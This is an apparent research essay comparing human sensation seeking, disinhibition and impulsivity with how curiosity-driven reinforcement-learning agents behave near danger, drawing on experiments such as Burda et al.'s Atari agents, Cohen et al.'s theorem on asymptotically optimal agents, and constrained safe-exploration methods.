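Together, the two maze experiments are good evidence that a novelty reward describes how people explore when they are looking for something. This supports comparing people with curious agents, because some of those agents use the same share-of-visits formula.

Every reward in the comparison increases with novelty, surprise or information, and the researchers did not fit one that peaks in the middle, so the result isn't evidence for an optimal level of arousal. Fitting one probably wouldn't have helped, because pictures on a screen are unlikely to overwhelm anyone. If people have a preferred level of stimulation and the maze kept them well below it, they would always have welcomed more novelty, and models with and without a peak would have made the same predictions. To distinguish between the models, an experimenter would need a maze that some people found too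 stimulating.

Novelty also isn't a measure of arousal. Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues, in *Curiosity-driven exploration*, point out that a large reward can be arousing even when a person fully expects it. They also note that individuals vary widely in how much they like novelty, and that some avoid it. An average preference for novelty explains little about why one person wants more of it than another.

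The 2025 experiment could not have answered that question, because the participants did not complete a sensation-seeking questionnaire. The model also used the same weights for novelty and money for everyone with the same goal value, so it produced no individual estimates to compare with questionnaire scores. The researchers excluded four people who took more than three times their group's average number of moves after first finding the goal, judging that they were probably not paying attention. Three of them had already found the 4-franc goal. They may well have been inattentive, but researchers studying sensation seeking would want to know more about people who keep exploring when there is nothing left to win.

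## What disinhibition is, and what an agent would have to do to show it

Psychologists use the word disinhibition for a taste for wild parties, a general lack of self-control, a failure to hold back a response in a laboratory task, and a weak reaction to punishment. These are only loosely related. A curiosity reward makes new things more attractive to an agent, which may then take risks to reach them, but it does not directly cause any of the four. To decide whether such an agent is disinhibited, we have to find out whether it takes risks because it is strongly drawn to excitement or because it is poor at holding back.

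### The party scale and the personality trait

The Disinhibition subscale of the SSS is mainly about parties, sex and alcohol. In one item, from a National Academies copy of the questionnaire, people choose between the view that heavy drinking usually ruins a party and the view that keeping the drinks full is the key to a good one. Someone could choose the second view and still have spent a month planning the party and booking everyone's taxis home.

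*The Effect of Pubertal Status on Self‐Regulation of Behavior and Executive Functions* makes a similar point about adolescents. They may deliberately drink or have sex, and go to great lengths to do so, which is hard to describe as a failure of self-control. They may also not know the risks, in which case the risks can't give them a reason to hold back.

The broad personality trait is closer to what most people mean by "disinhibition". *The effect of swearing on error-related negativity* follows Clark and Watson's definition, in which disinhibited people tend to under-control their behaviour. *Slovenian validation of the Capacity to Love Inventory* gives an example of a questionnaire item for this trait, in which respondents say whether other people would describe them as reckless. In the standard five-factor model, the trait corresponds to low conscientiousness. Sensation seeking often belongs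 with extraversion instead, although Maples-Keller and colleagues note that some analyses group it with disinhibition.

### Failing to stop

The stop-signal task measures restraint over fractions of a second. *Psychological and Clinical Parameters as Predictors of Relapse in Alcohol-Dependent Patients* describes a version in which an arrow points left or right and the participant presses the matching key as fast as possible. If a beep follows the arrow, the participant must not press a key. The beep first comes 250 milliseconds after the arrow, and the software then adjusts this delay in steps of 50 milliseconds based on the participant's performance. A later beep is harder to obey because the response is already under way.

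Researchers have to estimate how long stopping takes, because a successful stop leaves no response to time. If someone usually presses after 500 milliseconds and stops on half the trials when the beep comes at 250 milliseconds, their stopping time is about 250 milliseconds.

In a go/no-go task, the participant knows from the start of each trial whether to respond. For example, they might press a button for a green circle but not for a red one. *An exploration of relationships between associative and non-associative measures of inhibition* describes a model in which cancelling an action and refraining from one are separate abilities.

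Logan and colleagues found that students who described themselves as impulsive took longer to stop a response (a correlation of .315 among 136 students). They were no faster at ordinary responses, so the problem seemed to be in stopping. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* reports that some later studies confirmed the link and others did not. Most had between 20 and 92 participants, which is too few to detect a correlation of that size reliably.

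Other evidence suggests that questionnaires and reaction-time tasks measure different things. Hedge, Powell and colleagues (2020), in *Self-reported impulsivity does not predict response caution*, pooled five datasets with 296 people and found no evidence that people who rate themselves as impulsive respond on less information. *Eye-Tracking and Borderline Personality Disorder* reports that people with this disorder rate themselves as impulsive but perform largely normally on standard stopping tasks in neutral conditions, and that they made more errors when researchers made them anxious or angry. A task in a calm laboratory may therefore miss failures of inhibition that occur only under strong emotion.

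### Gray's behavioural inhibition system

The psychologist Jeffrey Gray proposed that two brain systems compete to guide behaviour. A behavioural activation system drives people to pursue reward, and punishment activates a behavioural inhibition system that suppresses this pursuit. *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* reports that people who score higher on a questionnaire measure of the inhibition system hold back more after bad outcomes.

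The same review describes what happens when researchers damage the septum and hippocampus, the brain areas that Gray linked to inhibition. Animals become worse at passive avoidance (withholding an action that brings punishment) but often become better at active avoidance (acting to prevent punishment). They still treat punishment as bad, but they have mainly lost the ability to hold back.

*Midfrontal conflict theta and parietal P300 are linked to a latent factor* summarises a later version of the theory, in which the inhibition system responds to conflict between goals. For example, a mouse that smells both cheese and a cat wants to approach and to flee. The inhibition system stops what the mouse is doing, makes it look for more information, and strengthens avoidance until the mouse leaves or finds a sign of safety.

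If a weak inhibition system caused the personality trait of disinhibition, people high in the trait should show a weaker brain response to conflict. *A four-factor model of psychopathy assessed via neural reinforcement sensitivity theory* found a stronger response. This result came from a follow-up analysis in which most other comparisons found no difference, so it doesn't refute Gray's account. But it is a reason not to assume that disinhibited people are simply insensitive to conflict or danger.

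### The UPPS model

In 2001, Stephen Whiteside and Donald Lynam proposed the UPPS model, which separates several traits that can lead to impulsive behaviour. A later version, the UPPS-P, added positive urgency. The examples below paraphrase questionnaire items from *Assessing Impulsivity in Humans and Rodents*, and the personality domains come from Maples-Keller and colleagues.

| Trait | Someone high in the trait | Broad personality domain |
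|---|---|---|
| Negative urgency | Says regrettable things after feeling rejected | High neuroticism |
| Positive urgency | Gets into trouble when in a great mood | Not in the original model |
| Lack of premeditation | Seldom stops to think before acting | Low conscientiousness |
| Lack of perseverance | Is not bothered by unfinished tasks | Low conscientiousness |
| Sensation seeking | Enjoys taking risks | Extraversion |

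Sensation seeking fits least well with the other impulsive traits. *Impulsive dispositions and alcohol* describes a study in which MacKillop and colleagues looked for a common factor behind several questionnaires on impulsive personality. Sensation seeking loaded so weakly on that factor (below .2) that they left it out of the final model. Negative urgency is also more strongly correlated with psychological problems than sensation seeking is. *Recommendations for applying a multi-dimensional model of impulsive personality* describes a meta-analysis in which negative urgency had an average correlation of .34 with disorders and harmful behaviours.

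Research on gamblers shows the same separation. Maples-Keller and colleagues cite a study in which online poker players were high in sensation seeking, but players with a gambling problem were no higher than the rest. In another study, scores on the UPPS sensation-seeking scale correlated at −.03 with pathological gambling. Sensation seeking may help explain why people start gambling, but it doesn't seem to explain why some of them can't stop.

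People who are similarly drawn to thrills can also live very differently. Gomà-i-Freixanet compared prisoners, people who played risky sports, people in dangerous but useful jobs such as firefighting, and a control group. Thrill and adventure seeking was the only measure on which the control group differed from all three other groups.

### Pull and brake in adolescence

Adolescents are a useful test because self-control and the attraction to new and exciting activities seem to develop at different times. *The dual systems model* (Shulman, Smith and colleagues, 2016) reviews the model of that name, in which risk-taking peaks in adolescence because this attraction grows before self-control has matured.

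Steinberg, Icenogle and colleagues (2017), in *Around the world, adolescence is a time of heightened sensation seeking*, tested 5,105 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. Many items on a version of Zuckerman's questionnaire are about acting on impulse, so the researchers measured sensation seeking with six items on thrills and novelty, and planning with six others. Participants also did several tasks. In one, they drove a simulated car to a party and decided whether to stop at yellow lights. In another, they rearranged coloured balls on rods, and the researchers treated a longer pause before the first move as a sign of impulse control.

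| Measure | Age 10–11 | Age 14–15 | Age 18–21 | Age 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported sensation seeking, out of 100 | 56.0 | 56.8 | 62.2 | 56.2 |
| Junctions entered without braking | 41.7% | 45.0% | 43.5% | 38.7% |
| Self-reported planning, out of 100 | 69.6 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.0 |
| Pause before first move on hard puzzles | 4.4 s | 5.1 s | 6.2 s | 6.5 s |

When the researchers combined the measures, sensation seeking peaked at 19 and then fell, while self-regulation rose until the mid-20s and levelled off. The earlier American study, which found that sensation seeking peaked at about 15, used a different sample, and Steinberg and colleagues think differences in samples and measures explain such disagreements. The changes with age were modest. Self-reported sensation seeking rose by about six points between the youngest group and the 18- to 21-year-olds, while the standard deviation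 within each group was about 28.

The pattern did not hold in every country. Sensation seeking rose steadily with age in Jordan and showed no age trend in Sweden, Colombia or Cyprus. Self-regulation did not clearly change with age in Jordan or India. The study compared different people at each age, so it can't show how any one person changed.

Self-reported sensation seeking and planning correlated at −.26. If both follow a bell curve, about 58 of every 100 people with above-average sensation seeking would plan less than average, compared with 50 if there were no link. Each six-item scale had a reliability of only .63, and correcting for this would strengthen the correlation to about −.41. Sensation seekers therefore tend to plan less, but many still plan carefully.

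The correlations between tasks are weaker evidence than the age curves that sensation seeking and self-regulation are separate processes. The three measures of sensation seeking correlated with one another at only .03 to .07, no more strongly than some of them correlated with the measures of self-regulation.

*Beyond stereotypes of adolescent risk taking* reports that people who act without thinking tend to have weaker working memory (the ability to keep information in mind while using it), but that sensation seekers do not. Acting without thinking also peaks in adolescence and is moderately related to sensation seeking, so the two can easily look like one trait in a group of teenagers.

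Studies that followed individuals over time have given the dual systems model less support. *On Imbalance of Impulse Control and Sensation Seeking and Adolescent Risk* found three patterns of development, none of which fully matched the model's predictions. In *An Evaluation of Dual Systems Theories of Adolescent Delinquency*, the imbalance between sensation seeking and impulse control could explain a teenage peak in offending for only about 7 per cent of the sample. These results count against the model as a description of the typical teenager, but not against treating sensation seeking and impulse control separately, since the two developed differently in different people.

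### Giving an agent a weak brake

For an agent deciding whether to enter a room, pull and brake can be separate terms in one sum:

$$Q = w_n N + w_r R - w_c\,pL$$

N is the novelty of the room, R is any ordinary reward inside it, p is the chance of a loss and L is the size of the loss. The three weights, w, set how much each part counts. Staying out is worth 0, so the agent enters if Q is above 0.

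Suppose a new room has a novelty of 1, no ordinary reward and a 10 per cent chance of a loss of 20, so the expected loss is 2. An agent that gives novelty, reward and loss a weight of 1 each values entering at 1 − 2 = −1 and stays out. An agent that triples the weight on novelty values entering at 3 − 2 = 1 and goes in. An agent that instead cuts the weight on loss to 0.3 values entering at 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and also goes in. I will call the second agent novelty-heavy and the third loss-light.

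 A curiosity reward makes an agent novelty-heavy and leaves the weight on costs alone.

Designs that give curiosity a weight of λ and everything else a weight of 1 − λ are only an apparent exception, because raising λ shrinks ordinary rewards along with losses. With λ at 0.75, the agent gets 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 for the new room and enters, but it makes the same choices as an agent that triples novelty.

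### The swap test

We can tell the two agents apart by making the room familiar and replacing the novelty with an ordinary reward of 1, while keeping the danger the same. The novelty-heavy agent gets 1 − 2 = −1 and stays out. The cost-light agent still gets 0.4 and enters. An agent that takes the risk only for novelty is strongly drawn to novelty, while one that also takes it for an ordinary reward of the same size gives too little weight to danger.

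Other faults can produce the same result as a low weight on costs:

- **Random choice.** With the choice rule from the electric stimulation experiments and a temperature of 1, an evenly weighted agent enters 27 per cent of the time, whether the room offers novelty or reward.
- **A short horizon.** Suppose the loss comes ten steps after the agent enters. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected cost shrinks from 2 to 0.70, so the agent enters for either prize. With a factor of 0.99, the cost is 1.81 and the agent stays out.
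- **A failure to stop.** Suppose the room looks safe until a warning appears when the agent is halfway there. An agent that chooses afresh at every step turns back. One that commits itself to five steps at a time may be unable to, even if it gives the loss its full weight.

Changing when the loss or the warning comes separates these faults. An agent with a short horizon stays out if the loss is immediate. An agent that can't stop once it has started stays out if the warning comes before it sets off. An agent that gives losses little weight enters in both cases. The first two faults are closer to human impulsivity, and the third is closer to disinhibition.

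An agent may also enter because it underestimates the risk. If it estimates the chance of a loss at 2 per cent, its expected loss is only 0.4, and it will enter for novelty or reward. The test therefore works only once the agent has learned the odds. This matters for people too, since Maples-Keller and colleagues report that high sensation seekers rate dangerous activities as less risky in hindsight than low seekers do.

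The swap test can't distinguish an agent that underweights losses from one that overweights every kind of reward. Multiplying both novelty and ordinary reward by 3.33 leads to the same choices as multiplying losses by 0.3, because only the ratio of reward to loss matters. The two agents can be told apart if they can avoid the danger by walking further, with an effort penalty of 1 that counts fully for both. The agent that overweights rewards takes this detour because it avoids an expected loss of 2. The agent that underweights losses counts that loss as 0.6, so it goes straight through.

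With people, a researcher would first have to find out how much each person values novelty when there is no danger. If a sensation seeker would pay £3 to see a new place and most people would pay £1, the researcher should offer everyone £1 to take the risk. An offer of £3 would tempt the sensation seeker as much as the new place did, so the test would show nothing.

### What the formula leaves out

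An agent that gives losses a low weight does not behave like the animals with damage to Gray's inhibition system. Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit of reward to jump a barrier and avoid an expected loss of 2. An agent that weighs gains and losses equally jumps, but one that counts the loss as only 0.6 stays put. The damaged animals often became better at this kind of avoidance. To resemble them, an agent would have to undercount losses that result from acting while fully counting losses from doing nothing.

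The later version of Gray's theory resembles an ordinary agent even less. A designer could imitate it by doubling the weight on costs whenever a large gain and a large cost conflict. The novelty-heavy agent would then score the new room at 3 − 4 = −1 and stay out. A standard agent only adds up gains and losses, so it has no separate inhibition system that could fail. We can call its inhibition weak only by comparing its weight on costs with the weight its designer intended.

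In people, strong attraction may also weaken restraint. *Impulsivity links reward and threat sensitivities to substance use* describes a theory by Newman and colleagues in which signs of reward or threat raise general arousal, which encourages rapid and impulsive responses. The agents' choice rule has the opposite effect, making choices less erratic as the stakes rise. If the novelty and the loss both triple, the evenly weighted agent at a temperature of 1 enters 5 per cent of the time instead of 27.

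### Whether the distinction matters

Both agents enter the dangerous room, and for that one room it makes no difference why. Suppose the novelty is divided by the square root of the number of visits, as in a visit-count bonus. The novelty-heavy agent gets a net reward of 1 on its first visit and 0.12 on its second, and would get −0.27 on a third. The cost-light agent gets 0.4 and 0.11, and would get −0.02. Both enter twice and then stay away, so they run the same risk.

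The two agents behave differently in a familiar room with an ordinary reward of 1 on every visit. The novelty-heavy agent never takes the risk there, while the cost-light agent takes it every time and loses an average of 1 per visit. Someone who had watched them only in new rooms would not have seen this difference.

The remedies also differ, although a larger penalty works on both agents. The novelty-heavy agent stays out of the new room once the loss exceeds 30, and the cost-light agent does so once it exceeds about 33. Removing the curiosity reward makes only the novelty-heavy agent safe, because the cost-light agent will still take bad risks for ordinary rewards. Raising the weight on costs can make an agent too cautious if it already weighed costs correctly. At a weight of 1.6, the novelty-heavy agent stays out of the new room, but it also refuses an ordinary reward of 3 at the same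 risk, even though accepting would gain it 1 on average.

There is a similar division in people's drug use. Wong and colleagues cite research linking sensation seeking more closely to first trying alcohol and drugs, and impulsivity more closely to escalating and compulsive use. Safer forms of excitement might therefore do more to keep a sensation seeker from starting than to help an impulsive person stop. Researchers would have to compare treatments to test this, because knowing which trait predicts a problem isn't enough to know which treatment will work.

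## How curious agents behave near danger

Two 2018 papers by Burda and colleagues describe how curious agents behave around things that can kill them. In one, agents learned to stay alive without being rewarded for it. In the other, an agent kept jumping over a deadly skull that it could have left alone. The same curiosity reward can produce both behaviors, because the effect of death on that reward depends on where the agent ends up afterwards.

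### Agents that learned to stay alive

Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity rewards alone in 48 Atari games and several other environments. They removed the signal that normally tells an agent that a game has ended, because it can reveal the aim of the game. In Breakout, for example, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, an agent whose only reward is 1 for each step it stays alive will score well. Without the signal, losing the last life only changes the screen to the start of a new game, and the agent goes on collecting curiosity rewards from there.

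The agents avoided dying anyway. They had seen the start of each game many times and could predict it well, so returning there earned them little reward. In Breakout, the pattern of bricks grows more complicated the longer the ball stays in play, and running out of lives resets it to a uniform wall. In Super Mario Bros., curious agents reached 11 different levels and defeated bosses. When they controlled both sides in Pong, the rallies eventually grew so long that they broke the game's software.

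The paper reports as an observation that curious agents avoid death, but gives no count of deaths. Game scores offer indirect support, since agents that used an inverse model to summarise the screen scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75 per cent of the Atari games. But curiosity does not always help an agent survive or play well, and in a few games, such as Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than a random one.

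These agents received no penalty for dying. The reward that made them explore also made them cautious, so they had no separate restraint that could vary in strength.

### The agent that danced with skulls

Random network distillation gives an agent a bonus for seeing images on which a second network still makes large prediction errors. In Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues noticed that agents with this bonus often collected all the points they could reliably get and then kept interacting with dangerous objects. They jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Agents in Pitfall! behaved similarly.

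The researchers tentatively suggest that dangerous situations remain novel because they are hard to reach and survive, so the agent has experienced few of them. A record of the bonus during one game fits this explanation. As the agent passed through 17 rooms, the bonus spiked at eight narrow escapes from enemies. It also spiked four times when the agent lost a life, so dying could be novel too.

Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because an agent that keeps jumping over a skull soon has plenty of experience of doing so. The agent might continue because the skull and the agent's character can be in many combinations of positions, which gives the second network a lot to learn. The method also rescales the bonus during training, so even when bonuses shrink everywhere, the small differences between them might still influence the agent. Burda and colleagues did not test either explanation.

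Montezuma's Revenge does not deduct points for touching a skull, so an agent that died could lose only the points it might still have collected. The agent had few of those left when it started playing with skulls, so it had little to lose. Pitfall! does deduct points for some accidents, and the agent's average score in that game was −3, but the paper does not identify which objects the agent played with there.

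### What death leads to

Suppose an agent can attempt a dangerous jump that earns a bonus of *n* and kills it with probability *p*. Let V_here be the curiosity reward it can expect in future if it stays alive, and V_start the amount it can expect after dying. Leaving aside the small effect of discounting over a single step, the agent should jump if

$$n > p\,(V_{here} - V_{start})$$

The table uses a bonus of 1 and a 20 per cent chance of death.

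| Situation | V_here | V_start | Expected loss from dying | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much of the game is still unexplored | 10 | 2 | 1.6 | Keep away |
| Everything within reach is familiar | 3 | 2 | 0.2 | Jump |
| Each death leads to a new, unfamiliar level | 10 | 12 | −0.4, a gain | Jump |
| Death is permanent, and much is unexplored | 10 | 0 | 2 | Keep away |
| Death is permanent, and everything is familiar | 3 | 0 | 0.6 | Jump |

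Breakout resembles the first row, and Montezuma's Revenge late in training resembles the second. The two 2018 papers used different bonuses, and the agent that played with skulls also received game points, so they are not a controlled comparison. A better comparison, based on the third row, would keep the danger and the bonus the same and change only what follows death. If the explanation is right, an agent that had been careful should become reckless when dying takes it somewhere new.

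Burda and colleagues make a similar argument about a player who tries a tricky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. If a game over ended all her future curiosity rewards, she would be too cautious, because in reality she would only have to replay the dull beginning. In tests that did not reward game points, agents whose curiosity rewards continued after a game over explored more rooms than agents whose rewards stopped there.

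The argument holds only if an agent has to survive to find interesting things. Berseth and colleagues point out that in many environments, interesting things happen whatever the agent does. In one of their Doom tests, new enemies keep appearing and throwing fireballs, so a novelty-seeking agent can get novelty by watching and has little reason to learn to dodge. When the researchers added different intrinsic rewards to the games' own rewards, rewarding agents for avoiding surprise sped up learning much more than rewarding them for seeking novelty.

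The swap test, which offers an ordinary reward in place of novelty, would reveal little about the agents in Breakout or Montezuma's Revenge, because an agent with no penalty for dying would risk death for either reward whenever dying lost it little. This behavior is sensible given the agent's rewards, even if it looks reckless to a human observer.

### The theorem about agents that try everything

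Most games restart after a death, and much of reinforcement learning theory similarly assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. This assumption is called ergodicity. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied what happens without this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

The theorem is about "asymptotically optimal" agents. Such an agent must eventually do as well as possible from its current position, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Past mistakes don't count against the agent, so one that has fallen into a pit only has to do as well as any agent could from inside the pit.

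The theorem's only assumption about the real environment, which the paper calls No Heaven, is that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever. The theorem applies to a recognisable, recurring situation in which a particular plan has at least a fixed chance, ε, of destroying the agent. Under these conditions, with probability 1, either the agent is eventually destroyed or the danger stops being available to it. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent with no way to destroy itself must have lost much of its ability to act.

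The proof works by contradiction:

1. Choose any plan, such as jumping off a cliff, and any situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent carries out the plan there *n* times and never again.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the agent carries out the plan once more. From then on, it gives the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent never makes that extra attempt, so its experiences and its actions are the same in both environments.
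4. In the second environment, the maximum reward is always one attempt away. By the No Heaven assumption, the agent's actual rewards stay below it, so the agent never becomes optimal there.
5. An asymptotically optimal agent has to become optimal in every environment, including this one. It must therefore try every plan infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring.
6. If a plan has a chance of at least ε of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving *m* separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^m. With ε at 1 per cent, that is 37 per cent after 100 attempts and less than 1 per cent after 500. With unlimited attempts, it is zero.

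The argument depends on the imaginary environment in step 2, which can be extremely unlikely. An agent that weighs possibilities by their probability can ignore that environment, but not if it has to do well in every possible one. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough up would let him fly. He thought it unlikely and never tried, so he did not meet the standard for asymptotic optimality.

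Cohen and colleagues give an example of an agent that stops exploring for this reason. One button always gives a reward of 0.5. The agent initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a second button always gives 0; otherwise, the second button gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second button once at the start is worth 0.59 on average, against 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it always gives 0 rises to 102 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent sticks to the first button and may miss out on a better reward forever.

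Some curious agents fall under the theorem. Two of the three main asymptotically optimal agents that the paper reviews, BayesExp and Inq, explore by seeking the largest expected information gain. Most programs use different bonuses. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* describes a machine that offers a single choice between two modes at the start. One mode reveals whether an alarm will ever ring, and the other keeps a display of random digits and colours running. With a visit-count bonus and at least 64 steps to play, every reward-maximising policy chooses the display. The same is true of some rewards for surprise. Such an agent would still notice the alarm if it rang, but it gives up its only chance to learn in advance whether it ever will, so it doesn't try everything. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether an ordinary curious agent will destroy itself.

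Step 5 makes the agents that the theorem covers return to a bad plan even after it has gone wrong many times, so ignorance alone does not explain their behavior. They return because of what they might still discover, and they can give losses their full weight when they are not exploring. This resembles an excessive appetite for information more than weak restraint.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

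Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that never explores by itself. At each step, it estimates how much it would learn by letting a mentor act for a while. The higher the estimate, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.

If the agent, Mentee, does not look arbitrarily far ahead, its rewards provably match or exceed its mentor's eventually. The chance that it hands control to the mentor also falls to zero, because it starts with only a finite amount to learn.

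The researchers tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid where some squares contained rewards and others contained traps that gave −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor, BayesExp, Inq and a third asymptotically optimal agent. Those three agents all explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps.

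The remedy depends on how well the mentor knows the dangers, and this mentor knew where every trap was. Even with a good mentor, Mentee can walk into a trap while pursuing a reward if it draws the wrong conclusion from what it has seen. The paper compares the arrangement to childhood, when parents try to limit the danger so that children might break an arm but not their neck.

### Limits that novelty cannot outweigh

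Engineers more often keep danger in check by recording costs separately from rewards and setting a limit, *d*, on the expected total cost:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] \le d$$

The novelty-heavy agent in the earlier example entered a room with an expected loss of 2 because it valued the novelty at 3. With a limit of 1 on expected loss, it would stay out even if it valued the novelty at 300. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains models that control robots, notes that if a designer only subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward, actions with a high enough reward can remain the best choice even when they break the limit. An agent that takes such actions is the closest to a thrill-seeker, because it accounts for the expected loss and still acts for the larger reward.

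One common way to enforce a limit is to maximise

$$\text{reward} - \lambda\,(\text{cost} - d)$$

and to raise λ whenever the average cost exceeds the limit. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) instead uses a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. It applies this to agents whose only aim is to cover as much of their environment as they can.

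A limit on an agent's average penalty can still allow a rare disaster. A route with a 1 per cent chance of a penalty of 500 has an average penalty of 5, which is within a limit of 10, but the average over the worst 5 per cent of outcomes is 100. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that limit this kind of worst-case average. In one maze, a short route to the goal had a small chance of a large penalty from meeting a guard, and a long route had a small fixed penalty. An agent that considered only the average penalty took the short route. In some versions of the maze, a risk-averse agent took neither route and never reached the goal, apparently because it overestimated the penalty on the long route and explored too little to correct the estimate. When the researchers made the agent optimistic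 about actions with uncertain results, which is close to making it curious, it found the safe, long route.

Agents can also learn which states are dangerous. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) describes a method called MICE, which adds an intrinsic cost to the usual cost. The agent stores unsafe states in memory and counts an extra cost near them, so it tends to overestimate danger. This substantially reduced constraint violations during training. The intrinsic cost works like a curiosity bonus in reverse and gives the agent something more like an internal restraint.

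### Violations with and without curiosity

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence on combining curiosity with a safety limit. Its agent starts with some policies it knows are safe and learns a model of how its environment responds. It considers only policies that would stay within the safety limit even if the worst plausible version of the model were true. Among these, it chooses the one that leads to the states it is least certain about. What it learns there reduces its uncertainty, so it can accept more policies as safe.

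In two simple tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, this agent incurred no safety costs during ten rounds of exploration. Two comparison agents did:

- **No limit.** One agent explored out of curiosity without a limit on cost. It had no restraint to lose.
- **No pessimism.** Another had the limit but relied on the model's best guess instead of the worst plausible case. It broke the limit because it misjudged the risk.

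Safety had a price, since the cautious agent also ended with a lower reward than the others.

The researchers also tested an agent with the same safety limit but no curiosity. In three camera-based navigation tasks with rare rewards, the curious agent did far better and broke the limit only once. The agents had first practiced for 200,000 steps in which safety violations did not count against them, so they weren't new to the hazards.

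*Online Episodic Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found something similar on a small grid. An agent with an exploration bonus reached the target while avoiding forbidden squares, while one without the bonus had still not reached it after 1,000 rounds of training. A count of violations means little without a measure of success, because an agent can have very few violations without making progress toward the target.

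Curiosity looks more dangerous in the driving simulation from *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026). The agent had to overtake, turn left at a crossroads without traffic lights, and get through a T-junction. It was penalized for collisions and for leaving the road. The table shows how often these events happened during about half a million training steps, and the number of collisions in later tests across all three tasks.

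| Agent | Overtaking | Crossroads | T-junction | Collisions in later tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimistic exploration | 1,544 | 739 | 1,675 | 245 |
| Optimistic exploration, no limit on its cost | 3,215 | 3,589 | 3,837 | 143 |
| Optimistic exploration, limited by cost | 1,665 | 1,123 | 1,794 | 132 |

Limiting exploration cut the number of unsafe events in training by 57 per cent. The agent in the first row also estimated future costs differently, so comparing it with the others is less informative. Li and colleagues trained each agent only once. The unlimited explorer's test results also make it look better than it was, because it ran out of time in 887 of its overtaking tests.

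The unlimited explorer had been penalized for its crashes, but its exploration rule is optimistic about penalties as well as rewards. If its estimates of a manoeuvre's penalty average 2 and differ by about 1, it might explore as if the penalty were 1. It would then accept the risk for an ordinary reward of 1.5, while an agent using the average estimate would refuse. In the swap test, this would look like weak restraint. It isn't quite the same, because the optimism disappears once the estimates agree, whereas an agent that gives losses too little weight would go on doing so however much it learned.

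In the same paper's robot navigation tasks, where hazards were sparse, the type of exploration made little difference. All the agents underestimated the cost early in training, and Li and colleagues concluded that this was the main obstacle to safety. Those agents knew too little about the hazards, so more experience with them would help more than reducing the agents' curiosity.

### Whether curiosity has weakened restraint

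None of these experiments shows that a curiosity reward weakens restraint itself. Showing that would require an agent that has learned about the danger and normally avoids it because of a penalty. After the curiosity reward is added, the agent would have to take the risk for an ordinary reward that wasn't enough to make it do so before.

The nearest case involves agents without curiosity rewards. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) trained agents together with a safety filter, a separate program that corrects unsafe actions before they take effect. With the filter, the agents never broke the safety limits in tests. When the researchers removed it, every version of the agent did, although heavier penalties during training reduced the number of violations. This resembles disinhibition because the agents lost a restraint while their goals stayed the same, but the restraint had always been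 external to them.

Safety filters could still help measure restraint. *Platform-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safe Exploration of Cluttered Environments* (2025) compares eight reward designs for a robot that explores crowded spaces, and records how much of the map the robot covers and how often its safety filter intervenes. If a curiosity bonus led to more interventions in new places, that would show only that novelty attracts the robot. More interventions in familiar places with ordinary rewards as well would suggest weaker restraint.

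If the penalty for danger is adjustable, curiosity might even make an agent more cautious later. The penalty's multiplier, λ, may have to rise a long way to keep an agent driven strongly by novelty out of danger. Once the novelty wears off, the agent will be too cautious in pursuing ordinary rewards until λ comes down again.

A direct test would train two copies of an agent with the same fixed penalties, one with a curiosity bonus and one without, until both had learned how likely the penalties were. The experimenter would then switch off the bonus, make the dangerous room familiar to both agents, and offer a range of ordinary rewards for entering it. If the formerly curious agent entered for a smaller reward than the other, its restraint would have weakened. This could happen if the agent used one neural network to estimate both novelty and penalties, since learning about one might distort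 its estimates of the other.
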